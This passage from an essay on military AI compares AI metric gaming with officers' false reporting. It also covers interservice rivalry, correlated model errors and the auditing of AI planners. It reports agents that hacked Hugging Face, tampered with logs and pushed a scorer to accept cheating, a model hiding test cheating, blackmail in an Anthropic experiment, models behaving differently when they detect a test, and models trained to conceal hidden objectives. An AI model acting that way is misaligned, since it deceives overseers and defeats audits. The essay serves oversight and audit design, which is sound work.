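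In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity exercise broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that around 700 joined the attack. The investigators judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the exercise's scorer worked. In a separate summary, Greenblatt writes that the agents also spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

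The exercise required agents to find weaknesses in computer systems, so it may exaggerate how they would behave when scheduling supply trucks. But the agents did put great effort into a score that brought them no salary or promotion.

### How officers and machines differ

Officers who report a training session that never happened usually know the report is false, and many do it to protect their careers. But Wong and Gerras also describe what they call ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. After signing enough meaningless forms, an officer may no longer think of a false signature as a lie. Some officers also lied to help others, including a captain who falsified a report on a possible brain injury so that a platoon would not lose its lieutenant.

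An AI system can score well on a flawed measure without deceiving anyone. When developers generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest, they don't change the model, and it needs no information about the score. The selection alone can favour answers that exploit flaws in the measure. An AI staff that generated 10,000 war plans and submitted the one with the highest predicted enemy losses could choose a bad plan for the same reason, even if every plan was an honest attempt to accomplish the mission.

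The cases from 2026 look more like deception. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model tried to hide its cheating, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to alter records. Training may have taught these systems that hiding a shortcut leads to a higher score. An inspector would need to look for concealment whether or not they have anything like an officer's awareness of lying.

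Metric gaming therefore counts against the view that parochialism needs careers. Under a scheme like Ukraine's, where the score buys equipment, an AI-run force that gamed the score would also gain resources, and from outside it would look much like a service fighting for its budget. Gaming a metric is not parochialism in itself, since a machine could inflate a number that does nothing for its own organization.

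### Which safeguards carry over

Using several measures helps with both people and machines, provided that no single trick can improve them all. In Vietnam, the number of weapons captured was a useful check on the body count because captured weapons were harder to fake. Most of the Army's 180 metrics there evidently did not check one another this way. With a trained system, any measure added to its score also becomes another target, so officials should keep some measures out of both its training and its instructions.

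Inspection by outsiders is also applicable to AI-run forces. Wong and Gerras recommend sampling and audits for minor requirements instead of officers' signatures. If a tenth of a unit's reports are false, an inspector who checks 30 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false report. Inspectors of an AI system would also have to choose cases it couldn't predict and keep the records where it couldn't change them. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder.

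The most valuable checks are of outcomes, such as whether a road is still open six months after a force reports it secure. Outcome checks would also show officials when to stop optimizing. In the numerical example, checks at d = 2, 4, 6 and 8 would find true values of 1.6, 2.4, 2.4 and 1.6, so officials would know to stop between 4 and 6. If they checked only at 2 and 8, they would find 1.6 both times and miss the improvement and decline in between. But outcomes in war are slow to appear, and some appear only when the war is over.

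Other safeguards depend on the report's author being human. A machine has no honour or career to risk when it signs a report, as an officer does. Reducing the number of requirements would spare officers from having to lie about the ones they can't meet, but it would do little to stop a system from exploiting a flaw in a single score. Pentagon officials could also discount the reports they received because they had once written such reports themselves, but no official has been an AI planner.

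## Could civilians still use rivalry between services?

A minister who suspects that the air force is exaggerating can ask the navy. Interservice rivalry, the competition between armies, navies and air forces for missions, money and standing, gives each service a reason to reveal what another would prefer to hide. Van Evera argues that agencies can shape a country's view of the world partly because there is often no competing source. In 1960 the US Army and Navy provided such a source. Their low forecasts of Soviet missile strength gave civilians grounds to doubt the Air Force's higher ones. If every service relied on the same AI system, that kind of disagreement might disappear.

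### What civilians gain from rivalry

Huntington (1961), in *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services*, questioned the common view that rivalry wastes money and weakens central control. Between the world wars, he observed, each service had mostly fought civilians. The Navy and the shipbuilders opposed disarmament that both political parties wanted, and the Army clashed with educational, labour and religious groups over officer training in colleges. In the 1950s the services fought each other instead. According to a Huntington passage quoted in CSIS's *Bad Idea*, service chiefs tended to attack how the military budget was divided rather than its ceiling, which was convenient for a president trying to hold spending down.

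Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at MIT, argues that civilians should deliberately use rivalry between services. Someone who wants to know whether aircraft carriers are easy to sink should ask the Army and the Air Force as well as the Navy. Civilians who overrule one service can also find allies in another, which they need because few politicians can win an argument against generals and admirals who all agree. A service that fears losing a mission also has a reason to invent something better. Sapolsky adds a condition from his colleague Sanford Weiner, that services compete best when they are safe enough to plan but unsure of their future.

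Each service's advice is still biased. In work described by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Sapolsky and two co-authors expect the Navy to rank China as the main threat and the Army to rank Russia first, because each favors the threat it is best suited to meet. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, expects the Army to recommend artillery and infantry even when a cruise missile would destroy the target more cheaply, and doubts that services fighting over one budget will produce the best answer. That is probably right, but a minister who hears two biased answers at least knows there is a choice to make.

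### The bomber and the carrier

In 1949 the US Air Force and Navy fought over which of them would deliver atomic bombs. The Air Force was buying the B-36, an intercontinental bomber. The Navy had begun building the *United States*, an aircraft carrier large enough for planes that could carry atomic bombs. In April the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, cancelled the carrier five days after the shipyard laid its keel. A civilian in the Navy Department then wrote an anonymous paper alleging corruption in the bomber contracts. The House Armed Services Committee investigated and found no evidence of corruption.

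The committee's October hearings were more useful because members of Congress heard expert criticism of a weapon that the administration had already chosen, followed by the Air Force's reply. Admirals testified that the B-36 was too vulnerable to reach its targets and that the country relied too much on atomic bombing. Admiral Arthur Radford called the bomber a "billion-dollar blunder". The administration soon removed the Navy's top officer, Louis Denfeld, who had testified in support of the other admirals.

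The hearings informed civilians but did not change the decision. The carrier stayed cancelled, and the Navy got its large carriers only after the Korean War began. Some of the criticism turned out to be opportunistic. In 1949, naval officers condemned the atomic bombing of cities, but by the end of 1960 the Navy was sending submarines to sea with missiles best suited to hitting cities.

### Polaris

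Those missiles, called Polaris, are the best example of rivalry producing an alternative as well as criticism. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* explains that the Navy wanted a role in nuclear deterrence after the Second World War, and that missile submarines offered it one. Naval Gazing's *NWAS Polaris Part 1* describes how the Air Force refused to adapt its Thor missile for use at sea. The Army wanted to break the Air Force's monopoly on ballistic missiles, so in November 1955 it agreed to share its Jupiter programme with the Navy. The Navy later left Jupiter and developed the smaller Polaris.

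The Navy's bureaus of aeronautics and ordnance both had a claim to the missile, and their rivalry could have stopped the project. Admiral Arleigh Burke avoided that fight by creating a separate Special Projects Office and letting its head, William Raborn, take the people he wanted from the rest of the Navy.

An enemy knew where the Air Force's bases were but could not easily find a submarine. The Navy could therefore argue that a fixed number of submarines would be enough to deter an attack, whereas land-based missiles invited an arms race. Cote (1996), in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, finds a strong causal link between intense rivalry among the services, the Navy's decision to develop the Polaris missile as an alternative to Air Force weapons, and later improvements in the survivability of the Air Force's land-based forces.

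Cote compares Polaris with Trident II, a later submarine missile that the Navy developed when cooperation between the services was the norm. Like Polaris, Trident II was a better option than vulnerable land-based missiles, but the Navy treated it as a complement to them, and the land-based forces became no safer. Cote calls the evidence from this second case somewhat weaker. Two cases are also too few to rule out other explanations, such as the Navy having less to prove once it had a secure nuclear role.

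### Duplication, failed operations and the reform of 1986

Rivalry can be expensive. The United States built and deployed both the Thor and Jupiter missiles, though they had about the same range. Rivalry is also dangerous when it carries over into operations. In the failed attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, Marine pilots flew Navy helicopters to meet Army commandos and Air Force transports, and the full force had never rehearsed together. During the invasion of Grenada in 1983, Army units had trouble reaching Navy ships by radio.

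Services may also stop competing and start log-rolling, each supporting the others' programmes in return for support for its own. CSIS traces this to the Kennedy administration, when the services began to receive roughly steady shares of the budget. A service that can't take money from a rival gains more by asking for a larger total budget, so it has less reason to point out the rival's mistakes. *Bad Idea* compares the result to companies fixing prices.

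Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act in 1986 in response to the failures in Iran and Grenada. The Act strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the commands that run operations more power at the services' expense, and required officers to serve in a joint post before becoming generals or admirals. CSIS supports unity in operations but wants the services to compete over budgets and weapons. The services' budget shares had become steady about two decades before the Act, so it can't be the main reason that public rivalry declined.

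The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command has revived interest in the military reforms of 1986. Punaro (2026), in *The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare command*, writes that technology has changed but the department faces much the same question about what to do when a capability becomes central to how America fights. Congress answered it in two ways in 1986, by reducing the services' independence and by creating a separate command for special operations.

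A drone command with its own budget and career paths would compete with the existing services, and its officers could tell Congress about the weaknesses of tanks and carriers. But Ryan reports that the Pentagon plans to move its current drone efforts into the command. If the services' own programmes moved too, there might be nobody outside the command who knew enough to criticise drones. Congress could prevent this by funding some drone programmes within the services, although they would duplicate some of the command's work.

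### One command, one database or one model

Services that shared a command, a database or a model would be weaker rivals, for a different reason in each case. Officers whose promotions depend on the same commander have less reason to embarrass each other. Services that use the same database can still disagree about what to do, but they will share its mistakes. If the entry for a building is ten years out of date, a second service checking the target there will confirm the error. Services that use the same model could have different data and still overlook the same possibility.

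A minister with direct access to the Navy's data wouldn't need to wait for the Army to reveal a problem with the Navy's ships. But the minister would have to know what to look for, and a rival service usually knows that better.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Suppose three reviewers each miss a flaw in a war plan 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same errors, all three miss it 20 per cent of the time, so the second and third reviewers add nothing.

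Even partly shared blind spots remove much of the benefit of having several reviewers. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20 per cent of flaws, and half of those misses come from a blind spot all three share, while the rest are independent. All three then miss the same flaw in about 10 per cent of cases. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot hardly helps, since even a hundred of them would together miss 10 per cent.

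Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and about 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the best model from each of several firms may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

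These figures can't replace the percentages in the example of the three reviewers, because they don't measure how often two models are wrong about the same question. Some of the agreement may also come from questions with one tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too. Still, the results suggest that officials should not treat agreement between models as strong confirmation. Human rivals also share errors, since even the Army's and Navy's forecasts in 1960 were far too high.

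Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some applicants presumably deserved rejection by every employer, so not all of the gap is error. Similarly, an unusual war plan could fail to reach any minister if every service's model ranked it low.

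Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, also found that models' errors were correlated, but the patterns were distinctive enough to group models by them. A defence ministry could compare models' errors on its own planning problems and choose reviewers whose past errors overlap least.

### Substitutes for rival services

The services were useful to civilians because each had something to lose, knew things its rivals didn't, and could take its case to Congress. The table compares four possible substitutes on those points. Its judgements are inferences, since no force has tried these arrangements at scale.

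| Substitute | Something to lose | Separate information | Access to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival vendors on one network | Yes, their contracts | No, they see the same data | Yes, through lobbying |
| Separately trained models | Not by themselves | Some, if their training data differ | Only through people who run them |
| Standing red team | A little, but it may depend on the command it criticizes | Only what the command shares | Only if the law provides it |
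| Independent civilian model | A little, through the office that runs it | Only if that office gathers its own | Yes, if it works for Congress |

Rival vendors would have motives most like those of the services. A company would have reason to show that a competitor's AI planner had misjudged an enemy's air defences, but not that the force needed less AI, because all the vendors gain from a larger market. They could end up like services with steady budget shares, competing quietly and lobbying together for more money.

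A red team is a group whose job is to attack a plan as an enemy or critic would. In 2002 Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side in a large American exercise called Millennium Challenge and sank much of the US fleet in a simulated surprise attack. The organizers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. They had a practical reason, since thousands of real troops were waiting to take part, but they were also testing their own ideas about warfare. Van Riper had no power to make them accept the result, and the public learned what had happened because he complained.

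An independent civilian model would suit Congress, which already has its own budget analysts, but it would need to be accurate. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrates more accurate ones. A cheap civilian model that is less accurate than the military model it checks would therefore reject some correct advice, which would soon give officers an excuse to ignore it.

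All four substitutes are more useful for criticism than for providing alternatives. A model could have listed the weaknesses of the B-36, but Polaris required an organization that could build and crew submarines.

### Paying for criticism

Civilians could make machine reviewers compete by giving more work and computing power to those that find the most flaws. But this might bring back the budget-seeking that the rivalry was supposed to expose. Reviewers would have a reason to report trivial flaws and, if they could take over a rival's work, to exaggerate that rival's errors, much as the Navy Department's anonymous author did in 1949. Two systems that review each other every week might also learn to overlook each other's flaws.

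A fixed budget for reviewers would remove most of these incentives, but it would also remove the stakes that made the services try so hard. Losing those stakes may matter less with AI reviewers, which risk no career by criticizing a programme and so may need less reward for doing it. If so, civilians should keep the reviewers' rewards fixed and limit competition to the people and firms that develop alternatives.

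### A test with planted errors

An exercise could test whether separately built systems catch each other's mistakes. Referees would take 200 plans written by one system and plant an error in each, such as a wrong fuel range, an outdated target or an inflated estimate of the enemy. Two other systems would review every plan. If each missed 40 errors, they would both miss about eight of the same ones if their mistakes were independent, and all 40 if their mistakes overlapped completely. A result near eight would support using different models as substitutes for rival services, while a result near 40 would mean that the second reviewer caught almost nothing the first had missed.

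The referees should include some sound plans so they can count false objections, and should also have the system that wrote the plans review them. Officers from a rival service should review the same plans as a baseline, since they are the reviewers the machines would have to replace. Some of the errors should be in the shared database, so that a reviewer could find them only with information from elsewhere. If the officers caught those errors and the machines didn't, the force would need separate sources of information more than another model.

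The exercise should continue until a finding reaches someone playing a member of Congress. Referees could let the commander whose plan is under review edit the reviewers' reports, as a real commander might, and then count how many of the planted errors the reports still mention at the end.

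## Can civilians audit the doctrine built into a military AI system?

A reviewer can catch a mistake in one plan but may miss a preference for attack that runs through hundreds of plans, each of which looks sensible. To find such a preference, civilians would have to examine the system that writes the plans, and they have tried something similar with human planners.

### McNamara's analysts

Robert McNamara, who became US defence secretary in 1961, wanted civilians of his own to check what the services told him. The Joint Chiefs had given his predecessors a list of forces without costs, and the comptroller had given them a budget that wasn't tied to a strategy. Alain Enthoven, who later co-wrote the 1971 study of the services' budget requests, built a staff to connect the force list to the budget. In 1965 it became the Office of Systems Analysis, with Enthoven as an assistant secretary.

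Enthoven (1968), in *Oral History Transcript*, recalled a 1961 Navy presentation on how many Polaris submarines the country needed. The Navy started with a list of targets and used probabilities to work back to the number. He thought the analysis was very neat, but it left out the Air Force, which then had most of the country's strategic nuclear weapons.

A flaw in the Army's case for defending American cities against missiles was harder to see, because the figures for future Soviet forces came from official intelligence estimates, which seemed beyond criticism. Those estimates assumed that the United States would not build a missile defence, but nobody in the Army had marked this as an assumption. If the United States did build one, the Soviets would have a strong reason to add decoys and extra warheads, which Enthoven's office calculated would make the defence ineffective. An AI planner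 could make the same error with accurate data, by using a forecast that its own plan would make obsolete.

McNamara had told Enthoven and the secretary of the Army to go through their calculations together and either agree or write down exactly where they differed. Most of their dozens of disagreements had little effect on the result, but the Soviet reaction had a large one. They gave McNamara figures with and without it and left him to judge which case was more likely.

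All of this required access to the services' studies. In 1961 Enthoven had advised McNamara not to demand every study, because the authors would come under pressure to distort them. McNamara demanded them anyway and told his staff to keep them honest, and Enthoven later thought McNamara had been right. Enthoven's original worry still applies to AI, since a developer who knows which records the auditors will read can train a system to keep problems out of those records.

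The Joint Chiefs resented civilian experts second-guessing their professional judgement, according to the Department of Defense's official history *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military*. Members of Congress objected when the analysis threatened programmes they favoured. Acquisition Talk's *Who should make multi-billion dollar decisions?* (2019) quotes Enthoven's complaint that some members didn't seem to want the better information he offered, but argues that it was of little use to people who didn't know its context. Melvin Laird, who took over the Pentagon in 1969, blamed McNamara's arrogance for the bad relations and gave the services a larger part in decisions.

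The office's modern successor, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, has had similar trouble. In 2011 its director ended its modelling of whole military campaigns, which significantly weakened the Pentagon's joint analysis, according to RAND's *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*. In 2023 the office did not endorse a faster schedule for building the Marines' amphibious ships, and the House Armed Services Committee proposed to abolish it (Defense One, 2023), but the office survived. An office that audited AI planners would need protection from legislators as well as from generals.

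Enthoven was describing his own work and was pleased with it, but he admitted telling a Senate committee that big errors in estimating the cost of new weapons had become much less likely. Within a year, many weapons were costing far more than his office had projected.

### Where a preference can enter

Enthoven could trace the Army's conclusion to one assumption in a written study. A preference for attack could enter an AI system at several points, and the people responsible for one point may know nothing about the others. The examples below are invented.

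| Point of entry | Example | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model has read far more military essays praising attack than praising defence. | Compare it with a model trained on different text. |
| Examples chosen by a service | An air force trains it on 500 "excellent" plans, of which 450 open with air strikes. | Read the examples and ask who chose them. |
| Objective | It maximizes territory captured in 30 days, so holding a border scores nothing. | Change the objective and rerun the plans. |
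| Menu of options | It can choose among three kinds of strike but cannot choose to wait. | Add the missing options. |
| Default settings | The supplier sets the temperature high, so unlikely actions appear more often. | Rerun the plans at other temperatures. |
| Prompt | The standing instructions describe the commander as bold. | Remove the word and compare. |

The small choices at the bottom of the table can change how a model behaves. In Elbaum and Panter's war game, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 per cent. Jensen and colleagues found that the order of options can also have an effect. When Llama had two options on arms control, it chose whichever came second 65 per cent of the time. Their arms-control questions also showed that a menu can leave out the answer a model would have chosen.

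Settings, menus and prompts are also the easiest things to change after an audit, because a staff officer can change them without altering the model. A clean result for the underlying model would be little evidence of how the system behaves at a headquarters that had rewritten the prompt. Auditors should therefore test the whole system as officers use it, including its instructions, documents and tools.

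### Designing the audit

The auditors would first save an exact copy of the system and write pairs of scenarios that differ in only one respect. If two things differed, the auditors couldn't tell which one changed the system's answer.

One pair of test scenarios could check whether the system judges attacks by the same standard whoever makes them. The system would estimate the same offensive's chance of success twice, with the same forces and terrain, once as its own country's plan and once as the enemy's. If it gave 70 per cent for its own side and 40 per cent for the enemy, it would be favouring its own side's offensives, as military planners did in 1914. Another pair could change only which service receives the money if the government chooses to attack. A third could present the same scenario in two languages, with a human translator checking that nothing else had changed.

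Each version needs many runs, in separate sessions and with the options in random order. The number depends on the size of the bias the auditors want to detect. Suppose a system recommends attack 30 per cent of the time when the army would get the money and 35 per cent of the time when the air force would. The usual formula for the number of runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

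where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.30 and 0.35, this is 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 runs for each condition. Telling 30 per cent from 40 would take only about 350.

The formula assumes that all runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. If the auditors ran 274 scenarios five times each and the system always gave the same answer to the same scenario, their 1,370 answers would amount to only 274 independent observations. Jensen and colleagues deal with this by treating the scenario as the unit of analysis. Using the same scenarios in both conditions recovers some of the lost precision, because a scenario that strongly favours attack then does so in both.

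A single run of each scenario would not be enough either, since models often answer the same question differently from run to run.

Collecting this many answers is easy with a machine but harder with people, who are needed for the human baseline. Officers from several services, and some civilians, should answer the same scenarios, because experts disagree too much for a few to represent the rest. Kahn and colleagues' aircraft study had 236 cadets. If the same number of officers were split between two conditions and answered one question each, auditors could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 percentage points or more. To detect smaller gaps, each officer would have to answer many scenarios, and would probably start to guess the purpose.

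The auditors should also decide in advance what counts as failure. If they make 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "bias" in a system that has none. A command that wanted to keep the system could report only the comparisons the system passed. A rule might require the system to stop drafting plans if changing who gets the money moves its recommendations by five points or more, and name an official outside the command to enforce this.

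Auditors should pass a system only if their tests show that any bias is small. Finding no bias isn't enough, because a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point bias would miss it one time in five.

### Models that recognize a test

An audit relies on a system behaving the same way under test as it does in use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, checked whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with a human baseline of 92 per cent.

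There is some evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of cases when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was being tested. Because the model's own statements determined the two groups, the comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference.

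Auditors would need many more runs if the system recognized even some of the scenarios as tests. Suppose it recognizes half and drops its bias in those. The gap between 30 and 35 per cent shrinks to 2.5 points, and the auditors need about 5,400 runs for each condition instead of 1,370. If it recognizes every test, no number of runs will reveal the bias. Auditors could make recognition harder by taking real planning requests from the archive and altering one detail, or by slipping test cases into a headquarters' ordinary work. The second method would need strict controls so that nobody acted on a fictional crisis.

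Auditors can also examine a system's weights and training data instead of only its answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that scored it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the one that could only converse with it did not. The teams knew they were looking for something, which made their task easier than a real audit. Still, a defence ministry that buys only the right to send questions to a supplier's model has the same access as the team that failed.

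*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger set of practice cases, with 56 models that researchers trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models about the behaviour doesn't reveal it. Some tools that worked well when researchers tested them individually were less useful to an AI agent running a whole investigation. The research is encouraging, but a planted loyalty is probably easier to detect than a mild preference for attack learned from thousands of books.

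### Stale results, secrecy and the lack of a right answer

Test results also go out of date. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the particular versions they tested, and a supplier may replace a model several times a year. If the supplier replaces it every month and auditors test it once a year, eleven of the twelve versions will go into use unexamined. A reasonable compromise would be for auditors to run a short set of matched scenarios after each update and a full audit after large ones. They would have to keep changing the scenarios, because developers could otherwise train the model to pass them.

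Secrecy keeps out most of the people who could do this audit. University researchers can test a commercial model, but not the classified version with its real war plans and targeting data. Cleared Pentagon staff can test that version, but their careers may depend on the command they are auditing. Cleared auditors who reported to Congress would be more independent, and could publish the method and the error rates without revealing the plans.

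The hardest problem is that there is no agreed standard of correct doctrine. Auditors can partly avoid it by using matched scenarios that differ only in which service gets the money, since that should not change the recommendation. But a system that always recommended attack would pass this test because its answer would never change. Comparing the system with human officers doesn't solve the problem either. In a German audit in 1912, those officers would have been Schlieffen's pupils, and a system that favored attack would have seemed normal because they favored it too.

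To check a consistent preference, auditors would have to return to Enthoven's method and ask which assumptions the recommendation depends on. If attack looks best only when the enemy fails to react, they can show this to a minister, who can doubt the recommendation without knowing the correct doctrine. Enthoven said that his office aimed to avoid disaster and gross waste, and that looking for the best answer would be foolish.

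### Who would do it

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Annett and Giordano consider it good but insufficient because it reflects what AI could do several years ago, and they want it reviewed every two or three years. Their proposed permanent record of decisions would also be very useful to auditors.

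A more basic gap for auditing doctrine is that the directive governs weapons, so a system that drafts war plans or ranks options but never selects or fires on a target may fall largely outside it. The June 2026 memorandum ordered a rewrite of the directive meant to make autonomous systems respect the chain of command. That wouldn't necessarily help, since a system can obey every order and still have shaped the choices behind those orders.

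The natural auditor would be the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to about 45, saying a review had found redundant and non-essential work. The office might manage with fewer people if software did more of the testing, but it would still need experienced staff to design matched scenarios and argue with a command about the results.

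The defence authorization act signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and to produce a department-wide framework for doing so by June 2027. The Pentagon must also tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09. The framework could include tests for doctrinal preference, but the department will write it and apply it to its own systems. McNamara's analysts also worked inside the department, but they had some independence because they answered to a secretary who wanted to hear objections. Enthoven thought the services would otherwise have gone around them.

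### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers also build limits into their models, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over who should set them. The National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*, from the end of May, reports that Anthropic objected to unrestricted government use of its models, including in fully autonomous weapons and AI-assisted surveillance. It also reports that the Pentagon ended a $200 million contract and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised objections about the use of Claude on classified networks.

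Hegseth wants the military to be free to use AI for any lawful purpose. There is a good democratic argument for this. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out a company's management. A general who discovered during a war that his planning system excluded a lawful option would be following a policy that no elected official had chosen.

Anthropic can reply that a supplier is entitled to decide what it sells, and that it may know better than the buyer where its product is unreliable. The law may also lag behind the technology, so "any lawful purpose" could cover uses that legislators never considered. Some officers share at least part of the concern. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, said troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in delivering lethal force.

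Anthropic sued, alleging that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against it, and the case was still unresolved at the end of May. The Pentagon pointed to its work with Google, OpenAI and SpaceX instead. A ruling on whether the government treated the company lawfully wouldn't settle who should set the limits.

A supplier's refusals can also introduce doctrine into a system. If a model refuses to plan certain strikes, they won't appear among its options, and the remaining options may look like the system's military judgement. If the Pentagon has the refusals removed, or switches to a supplier without them, the advice may change even though the enemy has not. Auditors should therefore record every limit and who set it, and repeat the matched scenarios whenever the Pentagon changes suppliers. Companies would give auditors better answers if they didn't expect to lose a contract for disclosing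 what their models refuse to do.
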